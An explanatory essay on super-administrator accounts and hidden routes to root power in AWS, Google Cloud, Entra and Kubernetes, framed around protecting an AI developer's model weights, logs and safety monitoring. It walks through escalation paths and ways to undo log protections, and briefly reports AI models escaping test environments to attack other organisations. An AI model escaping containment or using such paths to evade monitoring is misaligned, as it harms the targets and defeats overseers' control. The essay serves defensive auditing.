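# Super-administrator accounts in identity and access systems, and whether an AI developer can avoid them

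## How identity and access systems decide who may do what

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what in a computer system. It consists of two checks: authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorization establishes whether to allow it. Most companies run both checks through a few central systems, because nobody could keep hundreds of separate lists of passwords and permissions consistent. These systems need administrators too, and the highest-level account or role can change the access rules themselves, so it can give itself any permission. This account or role is called a super-administrator, and it has root power whether a person, a group, a program or an outside company holds it.

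Take an imaginary AI developer with these systems:

- One identity provider, the service that checks who someone is and vouches for them to other systems. Four employees are super-administrators there.
- One organization at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. At its top is a management account, which creates and governs the member accounts below it. One member account holds the company's model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.
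- One cluster of machines under Kubernetes, a cluster manager: software that runs programs across many machines. The company trains and tests its models there.
- A log archive, in an AWS account of its own.
- One domain name, which carries all the company's email.

### From login to log entry

Suppose an engineer at this company needs to read a file of weights. She goes to the identity provider's login page and gives her password and a second proof, such as a hardware key. If both match, the identity provider issues a token, which is a signed, time-limited statement of identity that other systems accept in place of a fresh login. AWS never receives her password. It checks the token's signature, which only the identity provider can produce, and accepts the name inside the token.

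The name has to correspond to a principal, which can be a person's account, a program's account, or anything else a system can identify and give permissions to, such as a role. A role is a set of permissions that people or programs take on temporarily, and it has no password of its own. The engineer takes on a role for reading weights and sends her request. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the request includes the action, the resource, the principal and circumstances such as the network address and the time. AWS checks these details against its policies, which are written rules listing the actions a principal may perform on which resources.

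AWS refuses every request by default, but a policy that explicitly allows the action overrides this. An organization can also set a service control policy, which limits what anyone in a member account may do, regardless of their own permissions. If it has set one, that policy must allow the action too. An explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission. AWS notes one exception to the default refusal, which is that it generally allows requests from an account's root user, the identity created when someone opens the account.

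Kubernetes runs a similar sequence when the engineer starts a test on the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of Bob, whose policy lets him read pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) in a partition named projectCaribou. The cluster denies his requests to change anything in projectCaribou or to read anything in another partition named projectFish.

Kubernetes keeps no list of people. It takes whatever username the authentication step produces, so a person who controls that step also controls who counts as which user. An administrator can install several authorization modules, and Kubernetes allows a request if any of them accepts it, unlike AWS, where a single denial blocks a request. A strict module therefore gives no protection if a lenient one is also installed.

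After authorizing a request, Kubernetes runs admission control, which can inspect the content of a change and reject or rewrite it. A single rejection at this stage blocks the change. Requests that only read data skip admission control, so authorization is the last check protecting anything the company wants to keep secret.

Then the action runs, and the system logs the principal, the action and the time. The entry identifies an account, so an investigator needs other evidence to work out whether the right person was using it. The entry can also be tampered with. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, that computer systems rarely relied on records of a break-in because a clever attacker could undo both the damage and the record. Keeping logs out of administrators' reach requires separate mechanisms.

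A token can remain valid after its holder's access should have ended. If the company dismisses the engineer at noon, a token issued at 11:30 may keep working until it expires, unless the receiving system checks with the identity provider again. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access to every object checked, and they were suspicious of any scheme that saved time by reusing the result of an earlier check, as tokens do. Companies accept this weakness for convenience and limit the harm by making tokens short-lived.

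### Using a resource and changing the rules about it

The engineer can read the weights. She cannot decide who else may read them, and the rest of the subject hangs on that difference.

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change the list, and so on upward. Suppose six engineers at the example company hold the role for reading weights. A complete audit of who could read the weights would have to count those six, everyone who can edit the role's policy, everyone who can add another engineer to the group, and everyone who can appoint people to any of these positions.

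The paper's glossary calls the usual arrangement "hierarchical control", in which each record of permission falls under another permission, forming a tree with a top. At the example company, the four super-administrators are at the top of the identity tree, and the management account is at the top of the AWS tree.

Each machine running Unix, the operating system that Bell Laboratories began in 1969, has an account named root, with user number zero, for which the system skips the ordinary permission checks on files. This was practical because a whole department shared a machine, and somebody had to install software, repair damaged files and help colleagues who had forgotten their passwords. Cloud services still have such an account and often call it root.

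The same pattern exists in the processor. In the simplest shared machine that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a hardware register confines each program to its own stretch of memory, and a single bit controls whether the running program may change that register. Only the supervisor program runs with the bit on. An error in the supervisor can give a user's program the wrong memory limits or the supervisor's own privilege. The problem of controlling who can change the rules therefore exists even before the system has human administrators.

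The paper also lists eight design principles, two of which come up in nearly every later attempt to limit root power. Least privilege means that every user and program should work with the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder defended it more as a protection against accidents than against crime, because fewer permissions mean less damage from an error and fewer programs to examine when something has gone wrong. Separation of privilege means that a lock should need two keys rather than one, so that when different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

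A super-administrator account violates both principles. It holds every permission, although its owner needs only a few on a given day, and ordinarily one login opens it. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a violation as a reason to review that part of the design carefully. That seems right here too, since a company that deleted its top accounts would soon be unable to repair its own access rules.

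### What an AI developer keeps behind these systems

The example company's design is close to the one in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Kubernetes to run the work and Microsoft's Entra ID as the identity provider. The paper puts unreleased model weights first among the things to protect. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, adds customer data and "critical systems across multiple cloud environments" to what the identity team guards.

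The assets that matter most are the model weights, the training cluster, the usage logs and the safety monitoring. Whoever copies the weights has the model without the cost of training it. Whoever controls the training cluster decides what the next model learns and can run the current one for their own purposes. Usage logs record what customers and employees asked the models to do, so they are both a privacy risk and the main evidence of misuse. Safety monitoring has settings that somebody administers, and it works only if its alerts are sent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that watch training runs and page the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to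 pause the activity.

One person with root access to all four could take the weights or run the model privately, delete the record and disable the alarm, and colleagues might have no way of finding out. This is partly why *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few researchers with privileged access seize power.

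People can have too much access without root power. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. If both descriptions are right, the company applied least privilege much more strictly to the weights than to the knowledge of how to make them.

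### Three ways the power goes wrong

A malicious insider is a person who has legitimate access and misuses it. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) describes the case of Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a maker of wireless equipment who had credentials for its AWS servers. In December 2020, Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. No login check would have stopped him, because he was logging in as himself. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible. He then joined the team that was cleaning up after the breach and, while on it, anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from his employer, about $1.9 million at the time.

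Insiders do not need administrative rights to do harm. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge concerns the recorder and remains an allegation. A court filing that AsiaOne cites also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, he was using access that came with his job.

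An attacker with a stolen account logs in as its real owner, using either the password or just a token, which works until it expires. OpenAI lists employee account compromise separately from unauthorized internal access, which is useful because the defences differ. Hardware keys and short-lived tokens make theft harder but don't protect against a dishonest employee. Cutting standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when no one is using them, helps in both cases because there is less to misuse at any given moment. OpenAI reported doing this in August 2026 as part of securing its research systems against its own models, so the intruder a company plans for may now be an AI model.

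An insider and a thief can look exactly alike in a log, and Sharp used this. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and prompted news stories claiming that an unknown outsider had gained root access to his employer's AWS accounts. The company's shares fell about 20 percent, losing more than $4 billion in market value.

The remaining threat is a leader who orders a subordinate to act, even if the leader has no special permissions. A clear case comes from finance. In its *Complaint* (2022) against two executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister fund Alameda, the US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, directed engineers to write exceptions for Alameda into the exchange's software. According to the complaint, one exception let Alameda's account go below zero, which no other customer's could do, and the engineers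 kept raising the limit on his orders until it reached tens of billions of dollars. Another exempted Alameda from the automatic sale of a customer's holdings when its collateral ran short. The money Alameda drew belonged to other customers. The SEC's *Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang, and Nishad Singh* (2025) reports that all three subordinates consented to judgments without denying the allegations.

According to that account, the engineers were authorized to edit the code, so an access system would have allowed each change as ordinary work. Bankman-Fried's name might not have appeared in any log. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, similarly singles out executives among insiders because they may face unusual temptation or pressure to subvert a very capable system.

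Leaders can also get their way without fraud. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Nobody there is accused of misusing an account, but the episode suggests that an objection may carry little weight when the person objecting reports to the person deciding. That is a problem for separation of privilege. Requiring two keys stops a lone insider or a thief who has stolen only one key. If both key holders work for the person giving the order, the second key protects the company only when its holder is willing to refuse.

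## What makes an account a super-administrator

An account has root power over a system if its user, starting from the account's current permissions and without needing anyone else's consent, can eventually give it any permission in that system. The steps may involve other accounts, programs and systems. Role names are therefore a poor guide to root power. An account called "administrator" may control only the office printers, while a help-desk account may be a few steps from controlling everything.

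Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s how to reason about such steps, and how far the reasoning can go.

### The access matrix

The usual starting point is a table that Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called an access matrix. Each row stands for a principal and each column for something to protect, such as a file or program. Each cell lists that principal's rights over that thing. At the example company, the engineer's row has "read" in the column for the model weights.

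The columns also include principals, so one principal can have rights over another. Lampson then gave rules for changing the table. The owner of an object can add any right over that object to any row. A principal whose right carries a "copy flag" can pass that right on and decide whether the recipient may do the same. A principal with "control" over another can remove rights from the other's row. Lampson was unsure whether owners should also be able to take away each other's access, but he offered a rule that lets them do so unless the access is marked "protected".

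Reading the weights doesn't change the table. If the engineer's read right had a copy flag, she could give that right to a colleague, and if she owned the file, she could give anyone any right to it. In these terms, a super-administrator is a principal that owns every column or can gain ownership of them all.

### Whether a right can ever spread

"Can come to" is the difficult part. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) adds a finite list of commands to a matrix like Lampson's. Each command checks that certain rights are in certain cells, then carries out a fixed series of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a principal or an object. For example, a command that lets a file's owner share it with a friend checks for "own" in the owner's cell and enters "read" in the friend's.

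They then asked whether, given a starting matrix and a list of commands, some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before. They called this the safety question. In practice, an administrator would ask whether a particular principal can ever obtain a particular right.

The question has a trivial answer if the file's owner stays in the matrix, because owners can always give their files away. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested deleting the trusted principals and then seeing what the others could do. When they modelled Unix, they excluded its superuser in a footnote. Leaving out trusted accounts makes sense for a user deciding whether to share a file, but someone looking for root power has to include them, since they are the accounts under examination.

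The paper's main result is that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly for every system. The proof relies on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of moves. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

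Harrison and colleagues showed how to make an access matrix imitate any Turing machine:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a principal, which owns the next cell along.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, which only the principal at the machine's current position has.
- Each move becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves onto unused tape, the command creates a new principal.

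The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always decided the safety question would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

This result matters less to a company with a few hundred accounts than it might seem to. It rules out only a single procedure that works for every conceivable system, and Harrison and colleagues said that designers should work on restricted or individual cases. The proof also assumes that the system can create new principals without limit. Without commands that create anything, the question becomes decidable, although it is still among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.

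The paper itself includes one restricted case, in which every command performs a single operation. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for it but admitted that such systems are unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected part of that analysis, which had wrongly treated rights as if they could only accumulate.

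Other researchers made more progress by fixing the rules in advance. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes a model with only four rules. It represents a system as points joined by arrows, each labelled with rights. A principal with a "take" arrow to another can copy any right the other has. A principal with a "grant" arrow can give the other any right of its own. Principals can also create new points and give up rights. Under these rules, algorithms can check whether a right could spread from one principal to another, and the time they take is proportional to the number of points and arrows.

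Snyder separates sharing, in which everyone cooperates, from theft, in which nobody who had the right at the start grants it. Theft is possible when the thief can get a "take" arrow to someone who has the right. Snyder allows for owners who are tricked into handing over something else that the thief needs. This fits identity systems well, since an employee who can reset a colleague's password has something very close to a "take" arrow to the colleague's account.

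### Working out what an account can reach

The textbook *Access Control Systems* describes take-grant as a generalization of transitive closure, which is the set of everything reachable by following links for any number of steps. An auditor can apply the same idea to a real company:

1. List every permission that the account has directly.
2. Add every permission that its user could obtain with one more action, such as changing a rule, logging in as another principal, or altering a program that runs under its own account.
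3. Repeat the second step with the larger list until a round adds nothing new.

If the final list includes the ability to assign any permission, the account has root power.

The procedure always ends if the number of possible permissions is finite and the list only grows. If the example company has 2,000 resources, counting accounts and programs, and ten possible actions on each, there are 20,000 possible permissions. Every round except the last adds at least one, so the auditor must finish within 20,000 rounds. The real number should be far smaller, because logging in as one more person can add hundreds of permissions at once. The order of the steps doesn't affect the final list, because gaining a permission never blocks another step.

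Real systems don't quite meet these conditions. People keep creating accounts, so the auditor should add a few imaginary ones to represent all future accounts, enough to satisfy any rule that requires several approvers. Some rules also take permissions away, such as explicit denials in AWS. The auditor can ignore these at first, then check by hand whether they block a path. Ignoring them produces some false alarms but doesn't hide any paths. An incomplete list of actions is a more serious danger. The method will miss every path that depends on a trust relationship between systems that the auditor forgot, or on a software flaw that nobody has discovered.

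We can apply the method to the example company, where five people at the help desk can reset an engineer's password and replace a lost hardware key. The company has barred them from changing the four super-administrators' logins. Three engineers maintain the deployment pipeline, the program that installs new software and settings across the company's systems. The pipeline has its own account, which can assign any role in those systems because it sometimes has to set up roles for new programs.

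| Round | What the help desk gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Resetting engineers' logins | This is the help desk's job |
| 1 | Everything a pipeline maintainer can do | It can reset a maintainer's login and use the account |
| 2 | Everything the pipeline's account can do | Maintainers can edit the pipeline, which then runs their instructions |
| 3 | Any permission in the systems the pipeline serves | The pipeline's account can assign any role |

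A fourth round adds nothing. The help desk can get root power in three steps, although each permission along the way looks reasonable for its job. Twelve people and a program have root power, though the company thought it had only four super-administrators. The other eight people and the program are hidden administrators, because their titles and direct permissions don't show that they have root power.

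The table also shows where to intervene. The company could bar the help desk from resetting the maintainers' logins. That would remove the help desk's root power but not the maintainers'. It could also require a second maintainer to approve every change to the pipeline. That would stop a maintainer who acted alone, but not the help desk, which could reset both maintainers' logins. Limiting the pipeline's account to the few roles it needs to assign would remove root power from both groups. I expect that to take the most work, since somebody has to find out which roles those are.

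Attackers have followed similar routes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a 2025 intrusion at a cryptocurrency company, which Google attributes with moderate confidence to a North Korean state group. The intruders began on a developer's workstation. They tampered with the company's deployment pipeline to obtain a token for one of its highly privileged accounts, then used administrator powers over the Kubernetes cluster. They eventually withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

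In another case, intruders went from a compromised software package to full administrator permissions in AWS in less than 72 hours, according to Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* describes the steps. The intruders stole a developer's token for the code-hosting service GitHub, then used the trusted connection between GitHub and the company's cloud to get temporary cloud credentials. Those credentials came with a role broad enough to create new administrator privileges, a path that a list of the company's human administrators would not have shown.

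The help desk is also a realistic starting point for an attack, because an outsider who fools its staff can use whatever power they have. Criminal groups have impersonated employees to get login settings changed, so Google Cloud advises companies to have help-desk staff verify callers by video or get a second manager's approval.

### Four powers that people call "admin"

The word "admin" covers at least four powers, and an account can have one of them without the rest.

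In Lampson's model, an owner can grant permissions. An account that can grant any permission in a system has root power immediately, and its user can normally grant it the other powers too. The exceptions are permissions that the system offers to no one, such as permission to delete data from storage that blocks all deletions until a set date.

Acting as others is a different ability. Lampson describes a simple system in which programs communicate only by messages, each labeled by the system with the sender's number. Senders can't change the number, so the recipient can rely on it. Anyone who controlled the part that attaches the numbers could pose as any sender, and whoever controls an identity provider is in much the same position. Being able to act as others leads to root power only if at least one of the available identities can grant permissions. A support tool that lets staff act as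 customers, but never as other staff, would not give them root power.

The ability to alter records is dangerous when combined with other access. Nickolas Sharp, for example, changed his employer's log settings to help conceal his theft. Someone who can only delete log entries gets no closer to the model weights, so an auditor who looks only for root power would miss that account.

Regaining control means getting back in after the company has removed the account. Lampson's "protected" mark is an early, legitimate example, meant mainly to keep a faulty program from locking out the person debugging it. A dismissed administrator might use a forgotten second account, a token that has not expired, or a mailbox that receives password resets. To test for this, the auditor deletes the person's account from the matrix and runs the method again from whatever the person still controls.

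Google Cloud reports a study of 1,002 malicious-insider cases that shows how often removing access comes too late or fails. Insiders took data in 909 of the cases, and in 255 of those they did so after their employment had ended. Some had changed the sharing settings on company files before they left so that their personal accounts could open them later. Access to particular files is much less than root power, but an administrator could leave a way back by the same means. The study used US legal documents, so it leaves out insiders who were never caught or taken to court.

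### Hard cases

A role that can read everything but change nothing still has root power if "everything" includes passwords, keys or live tokens, because its user can log in as other principals and change things through them. The intruders at the cryptocurrency company found database passwords stored where anyone with access to the right program could read them. If the role can't read any such secrets, it doesn't have root power, but it could still do enormous damage at an AI developer, because reading the weights is enough to steal them. A company that protects only its super-administrator accounts may therefore leave its most valuable files exposed.

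A deployment pipeline with owner rights has root power even though no person logs in to it. Lampson noted in 1971 that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs. Anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions without another person's approval shares its power, and so does anyone who controls the machine it runs on, since that person can bypass the approval step. If the pipeline automatically installs updates to an outside software package and runs them with its full permissions, the package's publisher may share that power too.

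An executive with no account has no row in the matrix, so the method starts and ends with an empty list. Under this definition, the executive has no root power, even with the authority to dismiss all four super-administrators. Someone else has to carry out the executive's orders, although that offered little protection at FTX, if the SEC's version of events is right. The distinction between authority and root power is still worth keeping because a person, unlike a computer given a valid command, can refuse an order or report it.

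If the cloud provider has to hand over the company's management account to anyone who proves that they speak for the company, an executive who can supply that proof can get the account without an employee's consent. The auditor should then put the recovery procedure on the executive's starting list.

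## Root and management accounts in cloud organizations

An executive who recovered the example company's management account would control the only AWS account in the organization that service control policies cannot limit, and could use it to lift those limits from all the others. In Google Cloud, whoever administers the company's Google user accounts has equivalent power.

### The parts of an AWS organization

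A company sets up an AWS organization from one of its accounts, which becomes the management account. The company can use this account to invite existing accounts to join as members, and AWS charges the members' bills to it. According to Towards the Cloud, an independent guide to AWS, the company can't choose a different management account later.

Companies sort member accounts into organizational units, which can contain smaller units. The example company might keep the account with the model weights in a Research unit and the log archive in a Security unit. A policy on a unit applies to every account inside it, and a policy at the top applies to every member account. AWS calls the top of this tree the root, which is a container that nobody can log in to.

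Each account also has its own root user with a separate email address. AWS describes accounts as a hard boundary, so one account's root user has no automatic power in another. If the example company has 40 member accounts, it starts with 41 root users, including the management account's.

### How AWS combines caps and permissions

A service control policy limits permissions but does not grant any. Resource control policies set similar limits on access to resources, such as a storage bucket (a container for files), and AWS offers them for only some of its services.

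AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes the result as an intersection:

effective permissions = S ∩ R ∩ P

Here S is the set of actions that the service control policies allow, R is the set that the resource control policies allow, and P is the set that ordinary policies give the principal. ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose an engineer's own policies let her read, copy and delete a file. If S contains only reading and copying, and R contains only reading and deleting, she can only read it.

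Service control policies (SCPs) at several levels of an AWS organization limit what an account can do. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action needs an explicit "allow" at the top of the organization, at every unit on the way down and at the account itself. A denial at any of these levels blocks it. The actions allowed by policies at the same level add together. In one of AWS's examples, two policies at the top allow two services each, and the accounts below can use only those four services, although the policies on their units allow everything. AWS starts every level with a default policy that allows all actions, so a new limit has to deny something or replace that default.

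Service control policies don't restrict every request, even in a member account. AWS's own services can act there through special roles that the policies don't cover, and the policies don't apply to people from outside the organization. If the log archive's bucket policy gives an outside auditor access, a service control policy can't stop that auditor from deleting files. A resource control policy can, because it applies to requests made to the bucket, including those from outside the organization.

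### A rule against deleting logs

Suppose the example company has a service control policy, attached at the top of its organization, that forbids deleting log files. Several people then try to delete a file in the log archive, which is a member account.

| Who tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator in the archive account | Refused | The administrator's own policies allow deletion, but the cap does not |
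| The archive account's root user | Refused | The cap binds root users in member accounts |
| An administrator from the management account, using a role in the archive account | Refused | The role belongs to a member account, so the cap binds it |
| The same administrator, after detaching the policy | Allowed | No cap remains |

Denying the root user's requests is especially useful because AWS would otherwise generally allow them. The cap would therefore stop a thief who had stolen the archive account's most powerful login.

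A service control policy that forbids deleting logs only delays an administrator working from the management account. She can detach the policy, delete the log file and reattach the policy, and service control policies don't require a second person to approve any of this. She wouldn't need to detach it to delete logs in the management account, because the policy never applied there. To stop her, the company would need something that doesn't depend on the policy, such as write-once storage, which blocks deletions until a set date.

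She could also turn off service control policies altogether. AWS then detaches all of them across the organization. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, so somebody has to reattach the others by hand.

An administrator in a member account may also be able to escape the organization's service control policies by taking the account out of the organization. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends a policy at the top of the organization that stops members from leaving or closing their accounts. Since July 10, 2026, AWS has attached one automatically, but only to new organizations that customers create through its web console. Older organizations have to add it themselves. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, attached the same policy by hand and confirmed that AWS refused an attempt to leave. The management account's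 administrators can still remove a member account at any time.

### Why the management account is exempt

The exemption most plausibly exists so that a company can recover from a mistaken policy. If someone removes the default policy at the top without replacing it, AWS blocks every action in every member account. Nobody working in those accounts could repair the mistake, because AWS would block the repair too, but an administrator in the management account can restore the policy. Without the exemption, the company would have to ask AWS to step in, so AWS's staff would hold the power instead.

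AWS also tries to prevent such mistakes by advising customers to test a new policy on a separate unit, moving accounts into it one or a few at a time, before applying the policy to the whole organization.

AWS exempts everything that the management account's users and roles do, which is more than recovery requires, since repairing a policy takes only permission to edit, attach and detach policies. A narrower exemption seems worth having because it would add a step that colleagues could notice, but the same people would still have root power, since they could detach the policy restricting them and then act freely.

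Service control policies do not restrict the management account, so they do not limit what an insider, a credential thief or a program with full permissions can do there.

### What the recommended protections remove

AWS's main advice is to keep programs and data out of the management account and use that account only for tasks that no other account can do. The company's resources are then in member accounts, where caps can protect them, and employees have fewer reasons to log in to the management account, which is exempt from the caps. An attacker who breaks into a training program would then be in a member account, where the caps apply.

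The advice doesn't limit the management account's access to the other accounts. When a company creates a member account from the AWS Organizations console, AWS automatically adds the role OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which has full administrative permissions in that account. Users in the management account can assume this role if they have permission to do so. Accounts that join by invitation don't get the role by default (AWS, 2025).

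The example company could delete the role from the account that holds its weights, but that would remove only one route into the account. Another is IAM Identity Center, the AWS service for giving employees access to many accounts, which runs in the management account by default. AWS's *Org Management account* recommends delegating Identity Center's administration to a member account. Even then, some tasks must still be done from the management account, including controlling who has access to it.

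AWS recommends checking every month or quarter who has access to the management account's email address, password, second login factor and phone number. It also recommends that recovering the root user not depend on any one person. This protects the company if someone is ill or leaves, but each additional person who can carry out the recovery could also gain root access.

#### Delegated administrators

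A delegated administrator is a member account that takes over some of the management account's work. Many AWS services let a company appoint one for that service only. In November 2022, AWS (2022) extended delegation to the organization's policies, so a security team can now edit service control policies without signing in to the management account. Tenable's *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies*, an item in a security checklist, calls for this setup.

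Fewer people then need the exempt management account, though it keeps all its power. Service control policies still apply to the delegate because it is a member account, but they restrain it only if it can't change them. The security company Wiz notes that an organization can limit each delegate to particular policies on particular units, but could also, unwisely, let every account change the policies that limit it. In the log example, a delegate with permission to detach the rule against deletion can do what the management account's administrator did.

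#### Removing the root users' logins

Until late 2024, every member account came with a working root login that the company had to protect. Large companies had hundreds or thousands of these logins, and their security teams stored and rotated the passwords by hand. In November 2024, AWS gave companies a way to centrally remove the passwords, access keys and second login factors of their member accounts' root users and to block password recovery (AWS, 2024). Once a company does this, new member accounts start without a root login.

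For occasional jobs that used to need one, AWS offers short root sessions, which last at most 15 minutes. Each session permits one of five tasks:

- Checking whether a root user has any login credentials.
- Deleting those credentials.
- Allowing password recovery again.
- Removing a policy that locks everyone out of a storage bucket.
- Removing a policy that locks everyone out of a message queue, which programs use to pass messages to each other.

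Only the management account or a delegated administrator can start a session. Service control policies still apply during the session, so a policy that denies all root access also blocks it.

At the example company, this reduces 41 working root logins to one. Removing the other 40 passwords is safer than asking 40 teams to guard them, because there is nothing left to steal. The remaining login, the management account's root user, is the most powerful one, and AWS says it must still exist with a known credential.

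Deleting a member account's root credentials is also reversible. AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts* notes that some tasks still require signing in as the root user, so the management account or its delegate can allow password recovery again. Whoever controls that root user's email inbox can then set a new password.

AWS strongly recommends delegating this feature to a separate security account. The administrators of that account can then reopen root logins and remove bucket policies across the organization. If the example company had protected its logs with a bucket policy that denied everyone access, these administrators could delete that policy unless a service control policy stopped them. An audit of root power therefore has to include them.

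### The top of a Google Cloud organization

Google Cloud arranges resources in a similar tree, with an organization at the top, folders below it and projects inside the folders. The Organization Administrator is in charge of the tree, and sets access policies and grants roles to others. The role has few direct permissions and cannot create a project. But its holders can grant themselves more roles, so it has root power by the definition used for the help desk and the pipeline.

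A typical Google Cloud organization belongs to an account in a separate system, either Google Workspace (Google's office software) or Cloud Identity (which manages users without the office software). The account's super administrators are the first to have access to a new organization, and they choose its Organization Administrator. They can also give themselves that role or any other role in the organization. Google Cloud says they can delete the account along with the organization and all its resources, and tells customers to assume that super administrators have full access to everything in the organization.

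A company can't remove this power from the super administrator role. Google Cloud's *Manage multiple organization resources* describes super administrators as having "irrevocable Organization Administrator privileges." If an Organization Administrator removed every super administrator from the access list, the super administrators could add themselves back. The company can only reduce how many people hold the role.

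Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* nevertheless recommends giving the two jobs to different people. It advises companies to keep super administrators out of everyday work, give them separate accounts for the role and send an alert whenever anyone changes an access policy. These measures should reduce accidents and make misuse easier to notice, but they can't stop a super administrator who is willing to set off the alert.

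A company that doesn't want its office-software administrators to control its cloud can create a second Cloud Identity account just for Google Cloud. That account has its own super administrators, so the power moves to different people. Google warns that keeping duplicate users is awkward. If the company instead gives existing Workspace users access to the new organization, a Workspace super administrator can impersonate one of them and regain access.

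The top position in AWS is an account within the organization, while in Google Cloud it is a role in the identity system, which Workspace customers may have set up for email long before they started using Google Cloud. An auditor who examined only the Google Cloud access list could therefore miss everyone with final authority over it. Microsoft's Azure similarly lets top administrators of its identity provider give themselves access to the cloud.

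Google now also offers organizations that don't need Workspace or Cloud Identity. Google Cloud's *Set up standalone organizations* describes an Organization Owner, who can appoint Organization Administrators and restore them if someone has removed them all by mistake. Google manages the owner role outside the ordinary access system, so an administrator can't remove an owner by editing the organization's policies. A company can appoint several owners so that it doesn't depend on one employee. At least one owner must always have an active Google Account, and a program's account can't be an owner.

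## Top roles in identity providers and cluster managers

AWS accepts the names that the example company's identity provider signs, so the provider's four super-administrators can usually get into AWS too, even if no one gave them a role in AWS. Identity providers differ in who else can take over the super-administrator role and in what the software stops super-administrators from doing.

### Microsoft Entra's Global Administrator

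Each customer of Entra ID has its own instance, called a tenant. The person who signs up for the tenant becomes its first Global Administrator. According to Microsoft's *Global Administrator* (2026), the role covers every administrative feature of Entra and of the services that rely on Entra logins, including email and shared files. Global Administrators can reset anyone's password, assign any role and approve any permission a program requests. They can also choose which outside identity providers can authenticate the company's users. They can now create, disable and delete the accounts that Entra issues to AI agents.

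Microsoft recommends having fewer than five Global Administrators, but counting them understates how many people have root power. A Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset a Global Administrator's password and manage their second login factor. A Privileged Role Administrator can make anyone a Global Administrator. Partner Tier2 Support, a role Microsoft has deprecated, can also reset Global Administrators' passwords, so an auditor should check that nobody still holds it. Microsoft also advises companies to protect any system that can manage or broker access to privileged roles, such as an automation script, as strictly as the roles themselves.

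In Entra, a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can remove the Global Administrator role from someone else. Global Administrators can't remove their own assignment, because that could lock a tenant out by leaving it with no Global Administrator. However, one Global Administrator could still remove all the others.

Entra also lets a company place accounts in a restricted management administrative unit, which mainly prevents accidental changes by administrators whose roles cover the whole tenant. Microsoft says the restriction applies to Global Administrators, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches Restricted Administrative Units in Preview* (2023) confirms that tenant-wide roles don't override it. But Global Administrators can manage these units and assign roles, so they can give themselves a role inside the unit and then change the accounts.

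### How a Global Administrator gets into Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, holds a company's resources in subscriptions, which are much like member accounts in AWS. Entra roles ordinarily give no access to these resources, and Azure roles give no access to Entra. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes an exception, in which a Global Administrator can turn on a setting that gives them the Azure role User Access Administrator at the root scope, the level above all the company's subscriptions.

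In Azure, User Access Administrators at the root scope can see every resource and assign access in every subscription. They can therefore make themselves Owner of the subscription that holds the model weights and copy or delete the files without approval from the team that runs Azure.

Like the AWS management account's exemption, this helps with recovery, since a company can regain a subscription after its last administrator loses access.

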